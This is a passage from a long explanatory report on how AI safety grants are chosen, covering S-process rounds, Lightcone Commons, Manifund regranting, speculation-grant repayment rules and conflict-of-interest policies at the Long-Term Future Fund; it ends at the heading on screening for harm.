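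| Taking turns, Ana has $40,000 and Ben $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Splitting shared costs, equal budgets | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Averaging the two evaluators' values | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Cost splitting would also stop Ana's trick from working in this example, because her total value would be 31 if she were honest and 30 if she understated her interest in the lab. With other preferences, a funder could still gain by leaving a popular project off the list and letting someone else pay for all of it.

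Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka says he wants people with strongly opposed views to criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of projects they all like. He can refuse to send a grant through the platform's own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

At the end of a round, all the funders must approve their final grants. If one of them changes a budget, the others can respond. If this goes on too long, Habryka may arrange a compromise or remove a funder. After the round closes, funders have two months to pay. Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from all future rounds and tries to find replacement money for the affected projects.

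### Paying evaluators by the dollar

A $100,000 grant made on an evaluator's advice costs the funder $105,000, including the 2% evaluator fee and the 3% platform fee. Funders owe the platform fee whether or not they use the platform's legal and payment services. Habryka reduces both fees for funders who give large amounts. At the full rates, the evaluators would share $400,000 from a $20 million round, and the platform would receive $600,000.

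An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. On those estimates, the first $40,000 would come to $500 to $670 an hour, though he says many evaluators will work much longer. The pay might attract experts who would not read applications unpaid, and finding such experts was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's main problems.

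Paying evaluators a percentage could also distort their advice, because they earn nothing by telling a funder to keep the money for a better opportunity next year. In 2021, evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund could treat holding money back as if it were another project, and some recommended returning part of the money. Lightcone Commons lets funders reduce their giving at any time, but doing so reduces its evaluators' income.

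The fee may also discourage careful work on small grants. An evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million, whether the money goes to one organisation or to fifty people who each need $20,000, even though checking fifty people takes far more time. Habryka believes many of the most effective grants are small, so the fee could work against one of his aims.

The percentage fee gives evaluators no direct reason to favour one project over another of the same size. Their income depends on how much money funders trust them with, so they have a stronger reason to please funders. They might find excellent projects and explain them well, or they might recommend what a wealthy funder already likes. Funders can compare evaluators' explanations and stop following anyone whose choices disappoint them, but they may not know for years which grants worked. No evidence yet shows how the fee affects evaluators'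 advice.

### Rounds from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Tallinn was the largest funder of two rounds that ran at the same time with different evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round recommended $9.16 million in grants. Lightspeed Grants, run by Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, recommended $9.62 million. Lightspeed had about five evaluators and also accepted individuals and projects without a charitable sponsor, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*.

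Its recommendations ranged from $1,000 for work on AI and biology policy to $493,000 for Orthogonal, an AI alignment group. Many organisations applied to both rounds, so Lightspeed's amounts were settled first, and the fund's evaluators took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much. Lightcone Commons builds on this experiment but has several funders instead of a single dominant one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had meanwhile begun dividing its evaluators into three tracks, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Main Track covers everything. Evaluators on the Freedom Track look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and those on the Fairness Track look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025. The amounts below are the fund's own figures, and the last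 column is calculated from them.

| Evaluators | Number | Expected | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Simulated average evaluator | None | No estimate | $3.58M | Not applicable |

The three Freedom evaluators directed nearly as much money as the six on the Main Track. At least $2.17 million of the Freedom evaluators' total went outside their theme, since applications aimed at freedom, alone or together with fairness, received only $11.82 million from all evaluators combined. The fund reports that evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially, so the tracks are a poor guide to what the money paid for.

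A single group of evaluators can supply nearly all of a recommended grant. The Freedom evaluators supplied all but $12,000 of the $1.01 million recommended for PIBBSS, and the Main evaluators supplied $1.42 million of SecureDNA's $1.5 million. If all three groups had needed to agree, neither organization would have received anything, because the Fairness evaluators gave them nothing.

The simulated evaluator in the last row, which the fund calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender, was meant to give some weight to projects with broader support. It adjusts everyone's values so that each person has equal influence, averages them, and then directs money like any other evaluator. It directed about a tenth of the round's money, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. None of the three tracks gave FAR.AI more than $170,000.

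The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges. The algorithm favoured applicants who accepted one, because each dollar Tallinn spent was supposed to bring in outside money too. If he pledges to match up to $100,000 of outside donations dollar for dollar, the project could gain $200,000. But if the outside donors would have given their $100,000 anyway, the pledge has added only his own money, and the project did not deserve the advantage. Lightcone Commons drops the automatic advantage and asks evaluators to judge how much new money a match would attract.

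### The 2026 rounds and the shortage of time

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to use twelve evaluators again in its main 2026 round. Six were to direct $10–20 million on the Main Track, and two groups of three were each to direct $2–4 million on the other tracks. Separate evaluators are handling the rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and the fund expects to announce their recommendations by the end of November. The main round's results were due in September, but no published recommendations could be found in early October.

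According to public accounts from inside the main round, evaluators had about 200 applications to consider, up from about 120 the year before, and were told to expect 30 hours of work. Spending all 30 hours reading would have given them nine minutes for each application, but they also had to discuss the applications, learn the software and attend meetings.

Zach, an evaluator in 2026, writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the organisers asked him to spend one hour looking at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and rating his interest in it. That allowed 18 to 24 seconds per application, which he found impossible. He thinks he read none of the applications in full. Many evaluators relied on AI summaries because the forms were long.

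Zach also believes some evaluators' numbers did not reflect their opinions. One experienced colleague entered values implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Zach objected, the colleague changed several of the values. Someone who thought they might be that colleague replied that the original numbers made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of Zach's criticism. Zach suspects that matching pledges caused further mistakes, because the organisers explained them late and several people probably left the default settings unchanged.

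He was particularly concerned that evaluators paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money and who else might fund it. If Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, would otherwise have covered an organisation's whole budget, a grant from Tallinn mainly saves Good Ventures money. Zach estimated that the fund's choices probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. This was a personal guess, made before the funder had settled the 2026 grants.

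Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the rounds, disputed parts of this account. He said that evaluators had to skim every application but form an opinion on only 50, and that the software let them divide up the deeper investigations. He also said the company does interview users, contrary to what Zach had heard. He did confirm one serious complaint. The edit log showed that the software had reverted one of Zach's notes to an earlier version and cut off three others, though staff could recover the missing text.

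He also defended the long form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. This makes sense for a fund whose evaluators are already overwhelmed, but a long form also deters busy people with good projects and gives each evaluator more to read. A scientist used to hundred-page government applications found the form fairly easy but agreed that it repeated questions.

Mowshowitz considers Zach's specific criticisms valid but still views the process favourably. He regularly spends more than the allotted 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, and felt short of time in 2026 despite already knowing many of the applicants. He thought the evaluation was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

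At Lightcone Commons, evaluators can choose to work only on subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings. Staff first read every application, rate it from one to five stars and label its subject. Mowshowitz plans to ignore most applications outside his main interests. This should give him more time for the others, but an unusual application may get only a brief look if it falls outside every evaluator's interests. Evaluators may rely more on the staff's ratings as the number of applications rises, since they need some way to decide what to read.

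### Large requests and familiar pitches

When he first served as an evaluator in 2021, Mowshowitz noticed that an organisation could improve its chances by asking for more money. Evaluators entered the value of a project's first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would become useless, and the app drew a straight line between the two by default.

Suppose a project's first dollar is worth v, additional money stops being useful at amount M, and the round runs out of money when the value of another dollar has fallen to c. The project then receives M × (1 − c/v). If v is 10 and c is 4, a project that can use $200,000 gets 60% of that, or $120,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, it gets $240,000, even though the value of its first dollar has not changed.

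Evaluators could bend the line to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought their corrections fell short. The designers planned to let evaluators draw any falling curve. Lightcone's funding orders avoid the straight line, but evaluators must still decide where to stop funding each project, and a large request can influence that judgement. After receiving a grant, an organisation that asked for $400,000 may also feel it has to spend it all, because leftover money would weaken its next request.

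Mowshowitz also saw the process favour projects that were easy to describe. Unusual plans took longer to understand than a plan to publish AI policy papers, which fitted a familiar idea of how grants help. Evaluators worried that applicants might be incompetent, untrustworthy or likely to cause harm, and had little time to find out. Applicants had an advantage if an evaluator knew them or knew somebody who did. More than half of that round's $9.6 million went to organisations that openly described themselves as part of effective altruism, although the fund itself was not part of the movement.

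These incentives were probably strongest in 2021, when the round had plenty of money and evaluators mostly asked whether a project was good enough. Now that more good applicants compete for funding, evaluators have more reason to ask which projects are best. Mowshowitz said in 2026 that the opening sections of his old account still seemed highly relevant. Evaluators are still short of time, so a familiar name or a simple story remains useful.

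Lightcone Commons uses a shorter form and lets evaluators recommend people who never applied. Habryka hopes that public disagreement among evaluators will expose misleading pitches. This will work better for large or well-known projects, which several evaluators are likely to examine, than for a $15,000 request that only one person reads.

### Rotating evaluators or a permanent foundation

Some of the S-process's problems come from using temporary advisers. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares it with a foundation whose permanent staff follow the same organisations for years. A foundation can offer a grantee $500,000 if it drops a risky project, and the grantee knows the same staff will probably decide on its next grant. An S-process evaluator who may not be invited back has less influence. Foundations can also choose a project that does not exist yet, recruit someone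 to start it and promise to fund it.

Someone who finds and funds research on reproductive genetics reported that this is hard to do without a reliable budget. Each new grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months, of background reading, searching and networking, which may be wasted if the money never arrives. People who can approve speculation grants before a round ends can do some of this work, but usually with much less money than a new biology project needs.

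The essay initially claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had no institutional knowledge. A commenter replied that 3 to 6 of the 6 to 12 evaluators typically return from an earlier round. Paid staff and the 30 to 40 people who make speculation grants also stay from year to year. The correction is fair, but an organisation may still have nobody from its last evaluation who is responsible for following its progress.

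Habryka thinks his version could preserve knowledge much better than Coefficient Giving does, though he accepts that this is unproven. Evaluators can stay on the platform between rounds, and future evaluators will see the comments that earlier ones chose to share. He also argues that Coefficient Giving's staff share a reputation and have reasons to appear united to their funder, while independent evaluators can tell a funder that a colleague is wrong.

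The essay points out that evaluators also compete for the funder's approval, so they may tell him what he wants to hear. Both effects are plausible. Open criticism helps a funder who wants to know where the evaluators disagree, but it gives less protection to a funder who follows only evaluators with views similar to his own.

### The first Lightcone Commons round

Habryka named seven confirmed evaluators for the first round: Mowshowitz, Caleb Parikh, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and himself. Soares and Mowshowitz had also evaluated the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, so an application that Tallinn's evaluators had turned down would be judged by some new people and some of the same ones. Parikh and Habryka helped run funds that are contributing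 money.

Applications closed on 23 August 2026. The organisers also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and another funding site, so some people could enter without filling in a new form. Recommendations were due by about 23 October. In early October the organisers had not published any results, and the list of funders and their amounts could still change.

One reader calculated that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that only the first round has a strict closing date, and that later decisions should take about two months on average. He hopes to start monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Successful applicants in the first round should hear in late October and receive the money within another month, though payments to some countries may take longer.

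## Letting one person approve a grant: regrantors and speculation grants

Regrantors and people who make speculation grants can approve a grant alone, without waiting for a funding round. The value of each speculation grant is assessed in a later round, when the budget it came from may be refilled. Regrantors' choices are not reviewed in a later round.

The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting in this field in 2022. Manifund's team wrote in 2023, when announcing its own programme, that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million in six months. That figure is second-hand and may include grants that the Future Fund's staff chose themselves. The Future Fund paid its regrantors, and in 2022 it considered regranting very promising for finding new people and projects. FTX collapsed before most of those projects could have shown results.

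Manifund started with about $2 million and 14 volunteer regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspected that the Future Fund's payments to its regrantors had created bad incentives, and he put off deciding whether to pay Manifund's.

### How a grant gets through Manifund

In 2023 an anonymous donor nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, and Manifund's staff chose those with budgets of $50,000. For 2025 Manifund announced ten experts as regrantors, each with at least $100,000 to grant. The staff look for people who have spotted talent early, can spare about five hours a month and have contacts that other funders lack. They mostly avoid professional grantmakers, but made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which rarely considers grants below $200,000. Donors can support the whole programme, add to the budget of a regrantor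 they trust or nominate a new one. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its costs.

Applicants can post a project on the website and wait for a regrantor to take an interest, but regrantors can also approach people who have not asked for money. After a regrantor chooses an amount and writes up the reasons, Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, the recipient is eligible and the project fits the charity's mission. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to the regrantor's judgment of the project in most cases. The recipient then withdraws the money, which can arrive less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation if necessary.

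Manifund's website shows who gave the money, who received it, how much it was and why it was given. Manifund advises people with confidential projects to apply elsewhere.

### Where the money went

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by July 2026. The grants totalled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. In the 2025 cycle (April 2025 to June 2026), regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. A later appeal to donors, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, puts the programme's total budget to date at $5.2 million.

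Manifund lists 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, half of them for about $6,000 or less. Ryan Kidd, who runs the AI safety research programme MATS, approved 38, including $600 to present a poster in Tokyo. Chen approved another 30. Together they made nearly half of the grants but spent about 15% of the money. Three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025, including O'Gara, do not appear in the list. They may have withdrawn or never found the time, which is a risk of relying on volunteers with demanding jobs.

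The largest recipient was Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, had asked Forethought to apply and gave $200,000. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 and explained that Forethought's work had led him and some of his collaborators into new areas of safety research. Alexandra Bates gave $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000.

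The five backers did not necessarily judge the project independently, though five are still more reassuring than one. Nanda's grant seems to have come first, judging by the order of the list, and the others could see it. Manifund advertises this kind of influence to donors. Its *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how one regrantor's public endorsement of a project in 2023 led two others to add money.

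Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, got all of its $150,000 from one person, Joel Becker, who has worked at METR. In April 2026 he approved $100,000 and $50,000 to keep the group going. He had praised its leader in writing before and thought that praise had held up. He also said that colleagues, one in particular, had heavily influenced his view, but he chose whom to consult and nobody else had to agree.

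Manifund's staff would have worried more about a grant like this if Lyptus had been an established organisation. In April 2025, Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined the staff, reviewed some of the programme's earlier grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and picked out three that he thought fitted regranting poorly. In one, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential test of AI systems, although Epoch already had large funders and the public could learn little about the project.

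Chen added that a grant deserves more suspicion if it is for $100,000 or more, goes to an organisation that already has plenty of money, and comes from a single regrantor who is extremely busy. Becker's grant was large and he made it alone, but Lyptus was at an early stage and needed the money to continue.

### Speculation grants as early money and an entry ticket

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls the people who make its speculation grants Speculators. One of the first was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), who announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Jaan Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities of his choice. Aaronson hoped his blog post would also attract applications that other Speculators might support. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* cautioned that individuals, not a committee, had chosen these grants, and that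 some might not match the fund's long-term aims.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's programme has grown from about $4 million to about $20 million. By February 2025 it had around 40 Speculators, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Applicants fill in the same long form as for the main round. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week but has no deadline for replying. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

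Speculators also largely decide who gets into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have received a speculation grant, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add applications without one, but rarely do. For the main 2026 round, Speculators had until 6 May, two weeks after applications closed, to make these grants.

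Under this rule, an unusual project can enter easily because it needs only one supporter out of 40, but entry is much harder for an applicant whose subject none of the 40 understands. The rule can also delay grants that are meant to be fast, because a Speculator may prefer to wait until the deadline and compare all the applicants before spending anything. Oliver Habryka has dropped this entry requirement at Lightcone Commons.

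### The repayment rule

Lightcone Commons calls its version of the speculation grant a direct grant. A funder gives someone a budget, and that person can pay a project immediately. If she gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allots to it goes back into her budget, and the project gets only the rest. The table shows how this works for four possible results of the round.

| Round allots to the project | Project receives after the round | Project's total | Returned to the grantor's budget |
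|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

The project never has to pay anything back, so the grantor carries the risk that the round will reject the project. A founder can hire someone in August without knowing what the evaluators will decide in October. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka encourages funders to go beyond simple repayment by enlarging the budgets of people whose grants the evaluators rated highly and partly refunding grants that only just missed. Each funder also decides whether to review these grants personally, have staff run through a checklist or let the money go out immediately. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but he eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least some money within one or two weeks.

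The Survival and Flourishing Fund also subtracts the early grant from what the project later receives, but it calculates the Speculator's refill differently. In the fund's own example, a Speculator, Alice, has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. The evaluators in the next round value that $50,000 relative to the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round. If they value it at $33,000 and Tallinn has decided to pay three times the measured value of all the speculation grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000. If he had paid the measured value only once, she would have had $183,000, less than the $200,000 she started with.

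Tallinn sets the total for refills, and the Speculators share it according to how the evaluators valued their grants, so one Speculator's success reduces what the others get. Because Tallinn sets the total, the programme's growth to $20 million shows how much he wanted to expand it and is not in itself evidence that the grants worked. If Alice is also an evaluator in the round, the software removes her own numbers before it values her grant.

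### Rewarding early judgement, or a good guess

Repayment gives more money to people who recognise a good project before others do, and the effect is large over several rounds. A grantor who starts with $50,000, spends everything she has before every round and is repaid 80% of it each time can eventually give away $50,000 / (1 − 0.8) = $250,000. With 40% repaid, the total would be about $83,000.

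But the first grantor may simply be better at predicting what the evaluators will like. She could give $10,000 to a well-known organisation that is almost certain to receive $500,000 in the round, and get her $10,000 back, even though her grant did little more than get the organisation some of its money slightly sooner. The second grantor might back an obscure project that the evaluators dismiss but that turns out well three years later. He would still lose his $10,000, because repayment depends on what the evaluators decide a few months after the grant, not on what the project achieves.

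Guessing what the evaluators will value is easier for people who know them. Four of the seven evaluators Habryka named for his first round also appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of Speculators. The fund tells Speculators that they may spend on projects the evaluators are unlikely to value, but anyone who often does so will have less to spend next time. Funders could reduce this pressure by setting aside part of each refill for old grants that now look better than the evaluators expected.

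Manifund's regrantors don't have to predict how a later funding round will judge their grants. Their next budget depends on what donors and Manifund's staff think of their record, so they can fund unfashionable work for longer. A regrantor who chooses badly may also keep a budget for longer, since no panel regularly assesses how valuable the grants were.

### Friends, strangers and second opinions

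Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training, is Manifund's favourite example of why speed matters. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in 2023, before it formally existed. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that this money was the group's first research funding and let them start months earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave them $500,000. Richardson thinks they would probably have received that anyway, so the main benefit of Manifund's funding was the earlier start. Hoogland believes that public backing from known experts also helped persuade later funders.

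The main backer, Evan Hubinger, had been Hoogland's mentor and knew things about him that he could not have learned from an application form. Regranting is supposed to make use of such knowledge, but it does little for someone with an equally good idea and no such mentor. A critic of the 2023 launch argued that regrantors who all know the same people will find the same projects, and doubted that the group included anyone from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that living there had basically no effect on his choices. Rachel Weinberg, who was building the website, conceded that the group had little representation even from Britain, because the team lived in San Francisco and knew people there.

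Manifund has since made geography one of its criteria. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), its staff listed 34 people they would like in the role and said they still needed more with unusual networks. They are also considering paying scouts, or building a database of everyone in AI safety and using AI to work out who should apply.

In 2023, another commenter accused Manifund of favouritism. Weinberg had a $50,000 budget and little experience, and she had just married Chen. Chen answered that they both needed to make real grants to build a good website, and that their main donor had known about the arrangement in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker, but said using the site had helped her improve it. When others asked why $10,000 would not have been enough for that, Chen replied that it might cover only one grant. Weinberg later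 became one of the four early backers of Timaeus. That counts in favour of her judgement, but the complaint was about how Manifund chose her.

The regrantors have funded a wide range of projects. In the 2025 cycle they supported an AI safety musical ($10,000), a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI ($100,000) and an experiment on needing less sleep ($1,150). A committee might well have rejected all three. But regrantors also gave $25,000 to PIBBSS and $28,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, two organisations for which Tallinn's evaluators had recommended far larger sums in 2025. The same people can also help choose grants for several funders. *Find funding fast* reports that another programme for small AI safety grants recruited three of Manifund's regrantors as its first reviewers.

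A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, who had also seen the FTX programme from inside, told Chen that he did his best work in a team and liked averaging votes. Chen agreed that voting made sense above some amount, perhaps $100,000, but preferred speed for grants below about $20,000. By that standard, 118 of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, with about a third of the money, were small enough for one person to approve. Four grants reached $100,000, and together they made up $500,000, a quarter of the total. Asking a second regrantor to approve those four would have taken very little time.

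Manifund's plans for 2026 could produce more grants of that size. Its staff argue that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because most experts know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. They offer no comparison to prove this. If they are right, they should recruit many people and keep each budget small. With $5 million, they would give 20 regrantors $50,000 each, which fits the argument, but they would also give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with, well past the first $100,000.

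## Checking for conflicts of interest, harm and legal limits

People who choose AI safety grants often know the applicants because the field is small. Grantmakers and applicants may have worked together, shared a house or applied to the same funders. Oliver Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund while running Lightcone Infrastructure, which also seeks grants and received $135,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors in the 2025 cycle. A funder has to decide how much say to give someone with a personal connection to an applicant. It also has to ask whether a project could do harm, why other funders turned it down and whether a charity may legally pay for it.

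### Personal ties at the Long-Term Future Fund

In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a discussion of the fund's August 2019 grant round, Habryka said the managers kept all applications in a shared spreadsheet. They noted possible conflicts, their own or a colleague's, beside the application, and the others decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. Up to then, they had always agreed with that manager's own view. Any manager could also veto a grant, so Habryka was confident that the fund would not pay someone if one manager thought another had a strong conflict and no independent evidence supported the grant.

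If a manager had worked with an applicant, the fund usually just noted it. If a manager lived with the applicant, the fund generally also asked outsiders for their opinions. Habryka expected managers to withdraw if the applicant was a current or former partner, though he didn't think this had ever come up. In one case, a manager met and began dating an applicant after the votes were final. When a conflicted manager's vote had affected the outcome, the fund disclosed the relationship in its published reasons and sometimes added a second assessment by a less conflicted colleague.

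In February 2020 the fund published a draft of formal rules, *Request for Feedback*, for comment. The draft required managers to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative, a current partner or a partner from the past year. With most other ties, they could vote if they disclosed the connection. An older relationship counted as substantial if it had involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks, and a friendship counted as close if the two people spent about four hours a month together.

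A separate CEA draft covered managers' own organisations, including any they had worked for in the past 12 months. Managers could not propose grants to these organisations or help decide on them, except to argue against a grant. A reader assumed that this would mainly affect Habryka, because of his connection with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Habryka had publicly reviewed the Center for the fund in 2019, before these rules existed. The fund recommended a $150,000 grant to the Center that August but did not pay it.

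### Recusal or disclosure

Several readers thought the 2020 draft was too lax. They wanted managers to stay out of decisions about close friends and housemates, and doubted that anyone could judge such people fairly. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict. The whole team could spend no more than about an hour on each grant, so if the informed manager withdrew, the others would have to reject the application or vote based mostly on their trust in that manager.

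The critics answered that a manager who withdraws can still share information, and that someone else then has to investigate properly. This argument is convincing for large grants. Five more hours of a second manager's time is worth spending on an independent look at a $200,000 request, but is hard to justify for a $2,000 conference trip.

Some readers of the draft feared that disclosure would deter applicants, because the fund might publish details of their past relationships. One suggested copying the Australian public service, where officials report conflicts to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a confidential record. Habryka worried that adding boards would spread responsibility so thinly that nobody felt it. He also defended the draft's blunt references to sex and drugs, which some readers thought would put off donors. He said that romantic relationships were behind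 more than half of the concrete abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest, and that vague policies had done nothing about these abuses.

EA Funds later wrote an interim policy for all its funds that came much closer to the critics' position on withdrawal.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | 2020 draft | Later interim policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Withdraws | Withdraws by default |
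| Housemate | May vote, but the fund publishes the tie | Withdraws by default |
| Close friend | May vote after disclosing the tie | Withdraws by default |
| Ordinary friend | Need not disclose it | No fixed rule |

Under the interim policy, managers who withdrew also gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. They could still give their opinion, as an outside referee would. If nobody else could judge the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, it preferred an assessment from someone with a conflict of interest to no assessment at all. In one of its examples, the only available expert on a research topic lives with the applicant, and the fund might make the grant anyway.

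The interim policy did not require managers to disclose conflicts of interest or recusals in public reports. This protected people's privacy, but donors could no longer tell which grants had depended on the support of a recipient's friend or housemate. The 2020 draft would have given donors that information, while letting more managers with conflicts vote.

A fund can also have a conflict with the organisation that houses it. EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* reports that the Infrastructure Fund had given CEA money for general costs and for its Community Building Grants. At the time, both belonged to the same parent charity. Managers closely associated with a recipient had to recuse themselves, but the fund could still make the grant. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, has a stricter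 rule. According to its page *CLR Fund*, the fund makes no grants to the Center or its affiliated projects. Donors can easily check whether a fund follows such a ban, but the ban would also exclude an affiliated project that deserved the money.

### Conflicts in S-process rounds and at Manifund

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, evaluators read through the applications, declared their conflicts of interest and voted on those conflicts at the first meeting. A conflicted evaluator could answer questions about an applicant but could not join the discussion or direct money to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who took part, thought these restrictions mattered less than one might expect, because another enthusiastic evaluator could fund the same project. He also concluded that applicants did best when their ties to insiders fell just short of a formal conflict. The rule prevents evaluators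 from funding their own employers, but has little effect when a group of people have all heard good things about the same applicant.

Manifund's regrantors explain their grants in public, and some disclose their connections. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and mentioned that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone. These two grants made up 44% of what Manifund's regrantors gave Lightcone in that cycle. Readers can consider the notes when judging a recommendation, but by then the regrantor has usually made the decision.

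*COI policies for grantmakers* quotes an even more permissive programme, which let people propose grants for "friends, coworkers, employees, and even yourself" but promised to screen those proposals more carefully.

### Moving the old fund's money to Lightcone Commons

Habryka was one of the managers who decided to send most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which he runs and where he is an evaluator. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that Lightcone waived its fees to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest.

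A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought bias in who receives the money was a more important problem. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this unavoidable, but acceptable if everyone recognised it.

The amounts support the commenter's point. The waived fees were worth about $100,000, while the choice of recipients affects the whole contribution of roughly $2 million. Lightcone also still benefits despite the waiver, because the contribution is about 8 to 13% of the $15–25 million expected in the first round, and a larger round is more attractive to applicants and other funders.

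In their defence, the managers say donors gave the money because they trusted these particular people. Lightcone Commons may also bring more scrutiny than the old fund, because several evaluators and funders can now see an application that one manager and the chair might once have handled alone. But each funder controls its own money, so an outsider who objects cannot stop the old managers from funding a friend. Publishing the managers' ties beside each grant would address the commenter's concern better than the waiver.

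### The charge of insularity

The most detailed criticism from inside came from a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, who wrote in reply to Asya Bergal's 2023 account of the fund's problems. The former manager said that fund managers had little time, training or support, but a fair amount of power. They relied heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, which made known applicants much more likely to get funding. They found it easy to support people from effective altruism and the overlapping rationalist community around the website LessWrong, but were much less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere.

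The former manager had stepped away to deal with the aftermath of the FTX collapse and chose not to return, partly out of scepticism about moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. The suggested remedy was to recruit from a wider range of people, hire managers with more time, and give them more support.

The long-standing donor who criticised the funds' closeness to Open Philanthropy in 2023 also complained about a lack of expertise. The donor had some experience of how diseases spread through the air and was stunned by how few specialists in that subject the movement relied on, given its attention to pandemics. In the donor's view, funders preferred "value-aligned" people, including friends and friends of friends, to the leading experts. The donor had seen a few examples but did not name them in public, and did not know how common the problem was. They thought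 it was less serious in global health and animal welfare, where better evidence makes favouritism harder to defend.

The 2019 discussion shows one way that networks affected who applied. A reader noticed that most people who received grants for independent AI safety research that year had little or no online presence, and named several active online writers who seemed to the reader like better candidates. Habryka replied that few such people had applied. Some of the grantees had come to the fund because another manager, Alex Zhu, had networked a lot with people interested in the subject.

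One of the writers the reader had named then said they had applied once and been rejected. They had no references because they knew few people in the field, though they had also put little effort into the application and had not needed the money. The reader had trouble joining private discussions because workshops were often closed or too expensive to travel to. Networking let Zhu find people the application form had missed, but only among those he could meet.

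Relying on personal knowledge is easiest to defend for small, early projects. A person asking for six months' salary has no accounts, staff or results to examine. A former colleague may know whether this person finishes things, admits mistakes and treats other people decently, which a form doesn't reliably show. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its conflict policy that connections give its staff useful context as well as creating conflicts. Habryka argued that under hits-based giving, the people who best understand why an unusual project could succeed are often socially close to it, so excluding them would lose some of the most valuable grants.

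This only partly answers the former manager's complaint. Knowing one applicant well helps a fund judge that applicant, but not the strangers in the same pile, who may be just as good. It also does little to answer the donor's complaint, because a friend can vouch for someone's character without knowing whether their science is sound. Acceptance rates for applicants with and without a prior connection would help test the charge of favouritism, but no published figures could be found.

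### Screening for harm

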